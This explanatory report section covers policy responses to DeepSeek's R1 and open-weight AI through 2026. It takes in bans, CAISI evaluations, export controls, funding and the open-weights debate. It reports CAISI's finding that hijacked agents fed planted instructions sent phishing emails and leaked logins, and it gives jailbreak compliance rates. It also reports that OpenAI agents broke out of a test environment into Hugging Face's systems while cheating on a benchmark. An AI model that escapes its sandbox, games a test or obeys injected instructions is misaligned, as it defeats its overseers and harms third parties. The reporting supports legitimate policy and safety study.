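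DeepSeek's being a Chinese company also changed what officials worried about. The senators' letter to Meta was about what third parties might do with LLaMA, but officials discussing DeepSeek were at least as concerned about what the company and the Chinese government might do. They often treated four separate concerns as one.

| Concern | Does it apply to a copy on the user's own machine? | Main measures |
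|---|---|---|
| User data going to China | No, only to DeepSeek's own app, website and API | Bans on government use |
| Censorship | Partly, because training leaves some of it in the weights | Official tests of Chinese models |
| Misuse of downloaded weights | Yes, and to American open models too | Safety tests, but no limits on publication |
| Loss of the American lead | Yes, and it would remain if DeepSeek had kept its weights private | Chip export controls; support for American open models |

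A civil servant who types a draft policy into DeepSeek's app sends it to servers in China. If the department runs R1 on its own computers, the draft stays within the department, though the model may still avoid questions about Taiwan.

### Bans on government use

Most of the earliest measures were meant to protect data. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app ten days after R1 came out, and Australia and Taiwan soon barred it from government devices. In the United States, the Commerce Department and the Navy did the same, and New York, Tennessee and Virginia restricted its use by government staff, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026).

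In February 2025 two members of the House of Representatives, Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood, introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek's app from federal devices. Josh Hawley, one of the senators who had written to Meta, had already proposed a much broader bill that would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology, with up to 20 years in prison for deliberate violations. Read literally, it could have made downloading R1's weights a crime, even for a researcher looking for flaws in them.

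On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used a 2018 law on federal supply chains to order civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. The department made the order public only in October, as MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports. Many contractors must also check their work for these agencies and report any DeepSeek product within three business days of finding it, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

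Most of DHS's reasons concern DeepSeek's own services, which store data in China, where the state has wide powers to demand it. But the order covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology too. An American contractor that runs R1 on its own servers doesn't need to send anything to China, so data storage is a poor reason to remove its product. DHS also warned that the models might contain malware, but according to IBTimes UK, the department cited research on flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is not evidence about the weights. Its warning about biased or harmful answers applies better to a privately run copy than these other reasons do.

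### The House committee's case against DeepSeek

The House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) joined most of these concerns in one document. (The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party.) The committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat released it together on 16 April. It had four main findings:

1. DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government classes as a Chinese military company.
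2. It secretly shapes answers to fit Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires.
3. It very probably used unlawful distillation of American models.
4. Its model appears to run on Nvidia chips, reportedly including tens of thousands that the US now restricts.

None of the four is about criminals or terrorists using the downloaded weights, which had been the main worry about LLaMA.

As evidence of censorship, the committee claimed that DeepSeek alters or suppresses up to 85% of responses (Taipei Times, 2025). The examples were subjects such as democracy, Hong Kong and human rights, and the figure is very unlikely to apply to requests for recipes or computer code. The committee blamed both automatic filters and built-in bias. Downloading the weights removes the filters but not the bias.

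The finding on chips also needs care, because DeepSeek may have bought now-restricted chips while they were still legal. Nvidia could sell H800s, which DeepSeek reported using for V3, to China until October 2023.

The committee recommended expanding export controls and enforcing them better, addressing the risks from Chinese models, and preparing for sudden advances in AI. It quoted an unnamed American AI executive who said the US lead was about three months, while others in the industry had claimed 18 months.

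### CAISI's tests

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other agencies.

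| What CAISI measured | Result | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | American lead |
| Cost | One American model performed about as well as V3.1 for 35% less on average | American lead |
| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January | American lead |
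| Agent hijacking | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely as American frontier models to obey malicious instructions | Security of users |
| Jailbreaks | R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, the American models to 8% | Misuse |
| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Party narratives | Censorship |

The hijacking result matters most to companies that build agents. An attacker hijacks an agent by planting instructions in something it will read, such as an email. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Keeping the weights on a private server does not prevent hijacking.

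The jailbreak figures are a weaker guide to deliberate misuse, because a criminal can remove the refusals from either gpt-oss or R1 by fine-tuning. The gap also depends on which jailbreak testers use, since academic testers earlier that year had found R1 only slightly easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's o3-mini.

CAISI's cost result surprised people who knew DeepSeek as the cheap option. CAISI compared the cost of reaching similar performance, which depends on how many tokens a model produces as well as the price per token. A model priced at $1 per million tokens that needs three million for a job costs $3, while a rival priced at $2 that needs only one million costs $2. The price per token can still matter a great deal to buyers. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports a later congressional finding that American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese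 ones.

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said CAISI's evaluation showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation supports his claim that DeepSeek was behind American models. But CAISI had tested only one foreign developer, so its results can't support a conclusion about foreign AI in general.

### Whether R1 showed that chip controls had failed

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but DeepSeek still built R1. Some critics concluded that the controls had failed. Others thought they had backfired by pushing DeepSeek's engineers to use scarce chips more efficiently. Nvidia has long argued that every chip it can't sell in China creates demand for Huawei, its Chinese competitor.

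In his January 2025 essay, Amodei argued that R1 made export controls on chips more important. He expected AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. He thought cheaper training wouldn't reduce that number, because companies would spend the savings on stronger models. If China also got millions of chips, he thought it might put more of its talent and money into military uses and take the lead. If it didn't, only the US and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while, and they might use them to build better ones and extend their lead.

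DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips didn't change Amodei's mind about export controls, because he thought the controls weren't designed to stop purchases on that scale. He estimated that 50,000 chips cost about $1 billion, so a million would cost about $20 billion, and he doubted that anyone could hide that much trade. The chips were reportedly a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. The US had always banned exports of the H100 to China, so DeepSeek had probably obtained those through smugglers or a foreign shell company. Nvidia had designed the H800 to stay within the first limits, and the H20 was still legal. Amodei took the mix as a sign that the controls were working, because a company with free access would have bought only H100s. He wanted the US to ban the H20 too.

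He also made a safety argument in an interview with Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk. If the US were two years ahead, he said, it could spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe, but if the two countries were level, neither would dare to slow down. He thought two years was the largest lead anyone could achieve.

Amodei's case holds only if the number of chips determines who has the strongest systems, the US enforces the controls, China cannot make enough chips of its own in time, and a lead of a year or two is worth having. On Huawei, he accepted that Chinese chips would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but thought the important contest would be over by 2030. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* disputed the choice he offered. Its writer would reluctantly prefer an American AI dystopia to a Chinese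 one, but denied that these were the only options.

Critics of the export controls also rely on assumptions. The argument that R1 shows the controls failed assumes either that they were meant to stop a model of that size or that DeepSeek's ways of getting chips would also work for millions of chips. The claim that the controls backfired assumes that DeepSeek would not have found its savings without them. Amodei denied this, and because V3's cost was roughly on the existing trend, there is little extra efficiency for a chip shortage to explain. American companies could also use DeepSeek's methods, because it had published them.

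### The evidence on chips since R1

Nobody has properly tested the policy Amodei wanted, because the US kept changing its restrictions on chip sales. Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025) describes the new restrictions that the Commerce Department imposed in April 2025, which covered the H20. In July the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, and in December President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200.

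Enforcement also had gaps. A Reuters report of November 2026, carried in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, refers to unpunished chip smuggling to China. Chinese companies could also use Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing any. The Commerce Department did not announce a rule against such remote access until November 2026, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

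Estimates in 2026 put the leading open-weight models, most of them Chinese, about four to eight months behind the best closed models. That lead is far shorter than two years, and a six-month pause for safety would use up most or all of it.

The gap was wider on some tests than the average lag suggests. In CAISI's 2026 results, published by NIST, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, against 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test that CAISI built, DeepSeek's model scored 44% against 78% for GPT-5.5. The private test is probably the better guide to how the models handle unfamiliar work.

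Supporters of the controls have a harder time explaining the progress of Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. The company is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. Yet the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the select committee, cites an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from general release five months earlier because it considered the model too dangerous. The committees concluded that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's broader cyber index put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, so the conclusion depends on which skill is measured.

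Chinese developers may have stayed close to their American competitors partly by copying. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale and linked six firms to the practice, including DeepSeek and Z.ai, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). If the agencies are right, the Chinese companies were benefiting indirectly from American chips. Access to chips could then still determine who reaches a capability first, but export controls alone would not keep that capability exclusive for long.

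Amodei's main prediction was about far stronger systems, so a small gap between today's models doesn't refute it. Critics can fairly say that the export controls, as the US applied them, did not produce the lead he wanted. Neither side can show how close China would have come without the controls.

### Why the White House encouraged open weights

After R1, the White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), issued in July, called for more open models rather than for American companies to publish less so that Chinese developers had less to learn from. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described this support as unexpected, because some officials worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the US shared.

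Supporters of LLaMA would have recognized most of the plan's reasons for favoring open models, such as flexibility for startups, use with private data and academic research. The plan also said that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. A foreign university that builds its courses and software around Qwen has less reason to buy American products later.

The White House did not cite DeepSeek as its reason for supporting open weights, and the section on open models in Trump's AI Action Plan names neither DeepSeek nor China. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) interprets the section as an attempt to reverse the spread of Qwen and DeepSeek. The inference is reasonable because the section calls for leading open models "founded on American values" and the plan elsewhere orders CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship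 and Chinese Communist Party talking points.

The plan proposed modest practical help, including a better market for renting computing power and more access to it for researchers. It let developers decide whether to publish their models and did not require them to pass any test first. A year earlier, NTIA had wanted officials to agree in advance on which dangers would justify restrictions. The plan assigned NTIA to help small businesses adopt open models.

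Under America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would work with developers to test whether frontier systems could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Institutions with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and check customers, a measure that lets a government reduce misuse without restricting model weights.

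### The UK's AI Security Institute

On 14 February 2025, less than four weeks after R1's release, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he mentioned DeepSeek only as an example of how suddenly innovation can happen. He said the new name better matched what people would expect the institute to do. Neither the press release nor his written statement to Parliament mentioned the company.

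One instruction in the speech does look like a response to DeepSeek. Kyle praised American companies for taking security seriously, then said the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". It would share the results with allies, but the government could not discuss them publicly.

The documents give better evidence that the government now cared about misuse than that it had lost interest in misalignment, though many people took the word "security" to mean both. Kyle set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, including on AI-generated images of child abuse. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists weapons, cyberattacks and crime and does not mention loss of control. But in the speech Kyle said the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human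 control, and that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

The written statement *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025) gives misuse as the institute's present focus, then turns to "the risks of tomorrow", which may come from the models themselves. Kyle also excluded bias and freedom of speech from the institute's work, though he said it had never concentrated on them. The press release quotes him saying that the work "won't change". The renaming is therefore fair evidence that ministers wanted to present AI risk as a matter of crime and national security and that they added staff for misuse, but poor evidence that they gave up on misalignment.

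The US Commerce Department dropped the word "safety" in June 2025, when it turned its own AI Safety Institute into CAISI.

### American policy on open weights in late 2026

By 2026 Chinese open models were common in American business. Uren reports that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, accounted for 60% of American usage in August on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, and its data excludes models that companies run themselves. Cursor, an American coding tool, had built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Airbnb told Reuters that it ran a few Chinese models only through American providers, which addresses concerns about data but not about dependence.

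In August 2026 the White House showed AI companies the government's main safety measure, a plan for voluntary testing of models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models would be exempt. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026), citing American media, reported that only closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities would go to the government for testing, though an open model might qualify later if its abilities jumped.

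This makes some sense, since NTIA had also wanted to test closed models for early warning about open ones. But testing before release matters more for an open model, which nobody can withdraw afterwards. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September has a similar weakness. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says it asks companies to monitor models during training and deployment, but open developers can reliably monitor only training.

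Congress favoured supporting American open models as a response to Chinese ones. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The joint report that the two House committees published on 20 November went further, proposing a national open-weight initiative with public computing power, shared testing facilities, and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. This access would permit American developers to do some of what the committees accuse Chinese companies of doing without permission.

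The report also recommended banning all Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The existing DHS order names only DeepSeek. In September, Reuters had found a US government website using Alibaba's Qwen to search proposed regulations.

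Uren liked the proposed initiative but found the report vague about what Chinese models would do to the companies using them. The report warned of risks that ordinary tests might miss, but he thought that was true of any AI system. The committees had firmer evidence of misuse, citing public reports that an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks in September and October with a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Neither banning DeepSeek from American offices nor publishing a better American model would stop such an attacker, who could download the American model too.

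In October, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed giving AI companies the exemption from competition law they want for cooperating against theft and distillation. In exchange, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The think tank conceded that few models would be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish.

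By late November 2026 the US still let private companies download and use Chinese models. Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing whether to make companies disclose that they use these models, but that it was unclear whether the idea had much support.

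## Changes in researchers' plans and funders' grants

In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, the AI governance researcher Alex Lintz told people working on catastrophic risks from AI to reconsider their work. His essay, "The Game Board has been Flipped", listed seven developments that he thought had made many existing plans obsolete. DeepSeek was one, and the others were forecasts that human-level AI would arrive sooner, Donald Trump's return to the presidency, the success of reasoning models such as o1, huge planned spending on data centres, companies' growing use of their best models in-house, and the near-absence of AI catastrophe from mainstream debate.

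Lintz concluded from R1 that China was perhaps 3 to 12 months behind the United States, rather than the two years many people had assumed. Like Clark, he thought that anyone with a strong base model could now add reasoning to it cheaply. He thought developers might keep publishing weights all the way to human-level AI, and said he had barely begun to work out the implications. In the short term, he expected R1 to help criminals with scams and cyberattacks and to help alignment researchers work faster.

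R1 also lowered his confidence in compute governance, the control of AI through the chips it needs. He feared that human-level AI might arrive before export controls had much effect, or might need no more chips than China already had. But he called this a small change and still considered chips a very important means of control. Like Amodei, he noted that cheaper training could make each chip more valuable.

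The work he recommended had little to do with open weights. He wanted more communication with the public and with conservative elites, demonstrations of dangerous or misaligned behaviour, a mass movement, contacts in the Trump administration, and more safety-minded people inside the leading companies. He also thought an international agreement had become more important, because the US could no longer count on a lead long enough to let it slow down. R1 contributed to that conclusion.

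Lintz had advised joining a leading company, arguing that outsiders would lose access to the best models. A reader replied that open models had moved closer to the state of the art over the past year or two, and that researchers outside the companies were mostly better placed than those inside. Lintz agreed that open models helped, but expected companies to become much more secretive as they approached human-level AI. He also suspected, without much confidence, that the Chinese government would stop DeepSeek from publishing weights. DeepSeek was still publishing them in April 2026, which favours the reader's view, though outsiders still can't study models that companies keep for internal use.

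Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, told the Guardian in January 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 meant a closer race, which is usually bad for safety. He argued that a developer with a large lead has time to be careful but will hurry if it thinks a rival has caught up. Sam Altman had said that same week that OpenAI would bring some releases forward because of DeepSeek.

Yoshua Bengio turned to safety research in 2023, after ChatGPT and before DeepSeek released R1. When he founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025, he cited deception and other signs of misalignment in leading models. His argument that R1 tightened the AI race doesn't depend on its weights being public, since a closed Chinese model of the same quality would have had that effect too.

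### From keeping capabilities scarce to preparing for their spread

Many people worried about misuse had hoped that a few supervised companies would build the strongest models and that nobody else could copy them. Clark's claim that R1 guaranteed proliferation cast further doubt on this plan. Eight months before R1, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which systems people build, and who gets them, becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. They wanted governments to work also on reducing the harm from whatever AI does spread. The NTIA proposed a similar idea, a "policymaking runway", in July 2024.

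Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, developed the argument in her April 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a reply to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They had proposed keeping dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner agreed that a single AI-assisted attack could be catastrophic and that society was not ready for one. Her essay doesn't mention DeepSeek or LLaMA.

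Toner distinguished two possible policy targets. One is the frontier, where each new record costs more than the last and few organisations can compete. The other is a fixed capability, such as being able to guide a novice through an attack on the power grid, and this gets cheaper every year. Export controls on chips can limit who reaches the frontier, but they can't stop someone from running a model with last year's capabilities on a few chips.

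She compared this with an imaginary world in which nuclear weapons need less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear controls have been easier to enforce. According to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck.

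### What an adaptation buffer is for

Toner's alternative was to make use of what she called an adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's appearance in frontier models and its wide availability. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. The useful length of the buffer is:

buffer = date of wide availability − date when the danger becomes clear

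Suppose a closed model becomes able to attack industrial control systems in January and an open model can do the same in July. Defenders have six months to prepare. If tests had given a clear warning the previous October, they would have nine months. If open developers had also waited until September to publish, they would have eleven. Toner supported both better forecasting and limited delays of this kind. She objected to trying to keep a capability scarce indefinitely, which she thought would require intrusive surveillance and still fail.

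She offered some examples of what to do with the time, while stressing that she was not an expert in either field:

- In cybersecurity, governments could warn the operators of critical infrastructure and help them change their practices, and pay for defensive tools built on the best available models. A software company with early access could find and patch its flaws before attackers have a comparable model.
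- In biology, suppliers of synthetic DNA could screen orders and customers. Governments could improve their systems for detecting outbreaks, stockpile protective equipment, and fund vaccines and antivirals that work against many viruses.

Most of these measures work whichever AI model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none. DNA screening already had support from both parties, since Biden's 2023 order and Trump's 2025 action plan both included it.

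How much anyone can do depends on the length of the buffer, which was roughly four to eight months when measured in 2026. That is long enough to patch a flaw in a web browser, which updates itself, but short for a water company that hasn't replaced its control equipment in twenty years.

The buffer can also disappear if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, a possibility Toner mentioned. DeepSeek did something similar for mathematics and programming when it distilled R1 into Qwen and Llama models, and anyone who had assessed the danger from those models a month earlier would have had to redo the work.

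Starting early also has drawbacks. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving such help. The laboratory trial with novices later suggested only a modest benefit. Her warning may have been premature, but when measures take years to put in place, it is better to warn too early than too late.

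### Harms without an adequate defence

The most serious objection to relying on adaptation is that there may be no effective defence to prepare against some attacks. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei feared that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. Regulators authorised the first of those vaccines about eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and most of the world waited much longer for doses. Even eleven months is longer than every estimate made in 2026 of how far open models lag behind closed ones.

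This comparison is a little unfair to Toner, because some of her measures can start before an attack. A government can buy masks, require screening and test sewage for unfamiliar viruses years before it knows which virus it will face. These defences would reduce the number of attacks and deaths, but they might not be enough, and Toner didn't promise that they would be. She wrote that she did not "particularly like our chances" if AI created several new threats at once within a few years.

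The objection also applies to sexual images made without consent, a harm people already suffer. Six months' notice would have given legislators time to ban such images, which has some value, but it would not have protected victims the way a software update protects a bank.

Where defence is weak, the case for delaying publication and controlling physical materials is stronger. Even then, a government might not be able to keep the capability secret permanently, because the cost of reproducing it would still fall. Toner excluded loss of control from her argument because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues were more willing to extend adaptation to it, and used loss of control to AI decision-makers as one of their examples.

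### Grants before and after LLaMA

Funding records are a useful check on public statements, because a funder that has changed its mind will usually spend its money differently. Records for early 2023 are harder to interpret because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Its charitable fund had been an important backer of work on AI safety and biosecurity, so simply comparing total grants in 2022 and 2023 would mix the effects of the bankruptcy with those of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and LLaMA.

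In November 2023, Open Philanthropy opened a call for tests of AI agents, citing "surprisingly rapid progress" in models like GPT-4 as background. It offered $300,000 to $3 million per project and closed the call after awarding $25 million. It wanted tests that would show whether agents could soon replace people in many professions, speed up technological research or cause large-scale destruction. Applicants could not use the money to study whether models refuse harmful requests. The resulting tests suit open-weight models because they measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, but Open Philanthropy chose this focus to settle disagreements about how capable agents would become.

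The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. It was set up to pay independent researchers to test frontier models. The British government had announced £100 million in April 2023 for a taskforce on "foundation models", the broad category that includes large language models. The announcement came seven weeks after the LLaMA leak, but it cited ChatGPT and Google's Bard as examples, and the government wanted the money to build national AI capability as well as safety.

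LLaMA more visibly influenced those who wanted more open models. In August 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced grants for individual developers of open-source AI, without giving the amounts. Several recipients were fine-tuning LLaMA models or compressing them for home computers. The work the firm said it admired included removing "censorship" from models' outputs, so it was partly funding what others considered dangerous. In December it led an investment round of about €385 million in Mistral. Unlike grantmakers, the investors hoped to profit, but the round was roughly forty times the AI Safety Fund's initial budget.

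Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, committed $30 million in March 2023 to Mozilla.ai, a new company that would build trustworthy open-source AI independent of the largest technology firms. Mozilla announced the commitment less than three weeks after the leak, so it had probably made most of its plans beforehand.

### Grants before and after R1

Open Philanthropy published two calls within about three weeks of R1's release. For the larger one, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, it expected to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 areas of technical research. Its two stated motivations, both about misalignment, were making AI agents of roughly human ability safe and finding methods that would still work on far more capable systems. One of the 21 areas, removing a model's knowledge of subjects such as virology, would also help against misuse of open weights, but it was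 not among those the funder marked as favourites.

The other call concerned tests of dangerous capabilities. *Capability evaluations are not on track*, from Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025), explains that existing tests were too easy, that the science behind them was immature, and that outside testers had too little access to models. Experts can't prepare a list of 21 research areas or a detailed call on testing in a few days, so the funder had presumably planned most of this before R1 was released.

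| Date | Funder | Programme | Sum | Main reason or purpose given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Mozilla | Mozilla.ai | $30 million | Independent open-source AI |
| April 2023 | UK government | Foundation Model Taskforce | £100 million | Safe use of AI and national capability |
| August 2023 | Andreessen Horowitz | Open-source AI grants | Not announced | A stronger open-source community |
| October 2023 | AI companies and philanthropists | AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Independent testing of frontier models |
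| November 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Tests of AI agents | $25 million awarded | Rapid progress and disagreement about where it leads |
| May 2024 | UK government | Systemic AI safety grants | Up to £8.5 million | Protecting society from the effects of AI |
| Early 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Technical AI safety research | About $40 million planned | Misalignment |
| July 2025 | UK government and partners | Alignment Project | £15 million | Keeping advanced AI under human control |

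The British government started its systemic safety grants, which were about society's ability to cope with AI, eight months before R1. It started the Alignment Project six months after R1, when the AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute. These programmes don't fit the idea that R1 simply moved attention from misalignment to misuse.

The annual totals in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (second half of 2026) are the best public evidence of how a large funder's priorities changed around R1's release.

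| Year | Technical AI safety, security and training of new researchers | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million so far |

The funder's AI safety and biosecurity budgets both slightly more than doubled from 2024 to 2025. Biosecurity received about 15% of the combined total in 2024 and 16% in 2025, so the balance between them barely changed. The 2026 figures can't be compared this way because one is a projection for the whole year and the other is a running total. The categories are also imprecise, since some AI safety grants address misuse and work on pandemics would be useful even without AI.

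Coefficient Giving gave two reasons for the increase. Its staff had come to expect transformative AI sooner, because of rapid progress, AI agents that write software and AI companies' extraordinary revenue. They also expected many new donors and wanted organisations to be ready for the money. Coefficient Giving didn't mention open-weight models in its explanation. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It had also recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be misaligned.

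Some biosecurity funders do cite misuse as a reason for their grants. In a call that closed in May 2026, Coefficient Giving warned that AI could make it easier for "bad actors" to develop new biological weapons. Longview, a philanthropic adviser that directed more than $50 million in 2025, also funded groups that assess whether AI could speed up biological misuse. These concerns apply to both closed and open models. An open release may have influenced a grant-maker who never wrote it down, but funders' stated reasons concern AI progress in general much more than LLaMA or R1.

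### The 2026 letter and Anthropic's statement

By July 2026, people were again debating whether governments should restrict open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the dispute to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering measures including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distilling American models.

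On 24 July a group of technology companies and investors published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). NVIDIA's copy lists 25 initial signatories, including Meta, Mistral, Mozilla and Andreessen Horowitz, and more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August. The signatories argued that open weights let more people build with AI, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They asked the government to provide shared datasets and tests, as well as computing power for startups and researchers, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

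The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including the developer's loss of control, but argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. They had an example from an incident that month, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack, closed commercial models refused to help on security grounds, so it used open models on its own machines, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). This is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders, but not that open models help defenders more than attackers overall. The letter's only specific example of an attack was also in cybersecurity, where defence is easier than in biology.

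Anthropic did not sign. In his statement, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about terrorists or criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, and it might well keep that model secret. He proposed three measures instead:

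1. Stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
2. Deter distillation on an industrial scale.
3. Require tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

He agreed with the letter about access and customers' control, but he didn't agree that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely and wanted tests to settle it.

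The third measure might restrict open developers more than Amodei's rejection of a ban suggests. An open developer might have to withhold a model that failed a test, as under SB 1047, unless researchers find safeguards that still work after the model is modified. Amodei mentioned early work on such safeguards by Anthropic and AE Studio. He also accepted that testing would be effective only if it were global, which means China would have to take part.

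Commercial interests fit the two positions fairly well. Axios observed that Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI, both then preparing to go public, sell access to models that only they control. OpenAI was less predictable. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, but OpenAI signed the letter within a few days.

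Some supporters of the letter suspected that AI safety groups were behind the push for restrictions. The blogger Scott Alexander, who shares those groups' concerns about superintelligence, replied in August in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that most of them had stayed quietly neutral. He knew of none that had campaigned mainly on open weights. He was neutral too, partly because he expected governments to act after a first serious attack. He preferred to save political effort for misalignment, where he expected no such warning.

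Alexander had once been more worried, and was among those who objected to OpenAI's original plan, in 2016, to share its work openly. He assumed then that advanced AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who obtained them could compete with the leading developers. He became less concerned once it was clear how much computing power frontier models need, because people who download a model can use it but, in his view, can't improve on it. That view is too strong, since Cursor built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but few people who download weights could afford to train the next frontier model.

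## Arguments on when misuse should take priority over misalignment

Scott Alexander would rather spend political effort on misalignment than on open weights. An official responsible for preventing pandemics might prefer the opposite, even if the two agreed about what every current model can do, because they could still disagree about how likely each danger is, how bad it would be, and how much more work could reduce it.

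### The case for putting misuse first

Misuse doesn't require a new kind of AI. If a model helps someone make a dangerous virus, the virus is just as deadly whether or not the model has aims of its own. People who think AI takeover is fantasy can therefore still worry about misuse. Misalignment causes a catastrophe only if a system pursues the wrong aims and people can't stop it.

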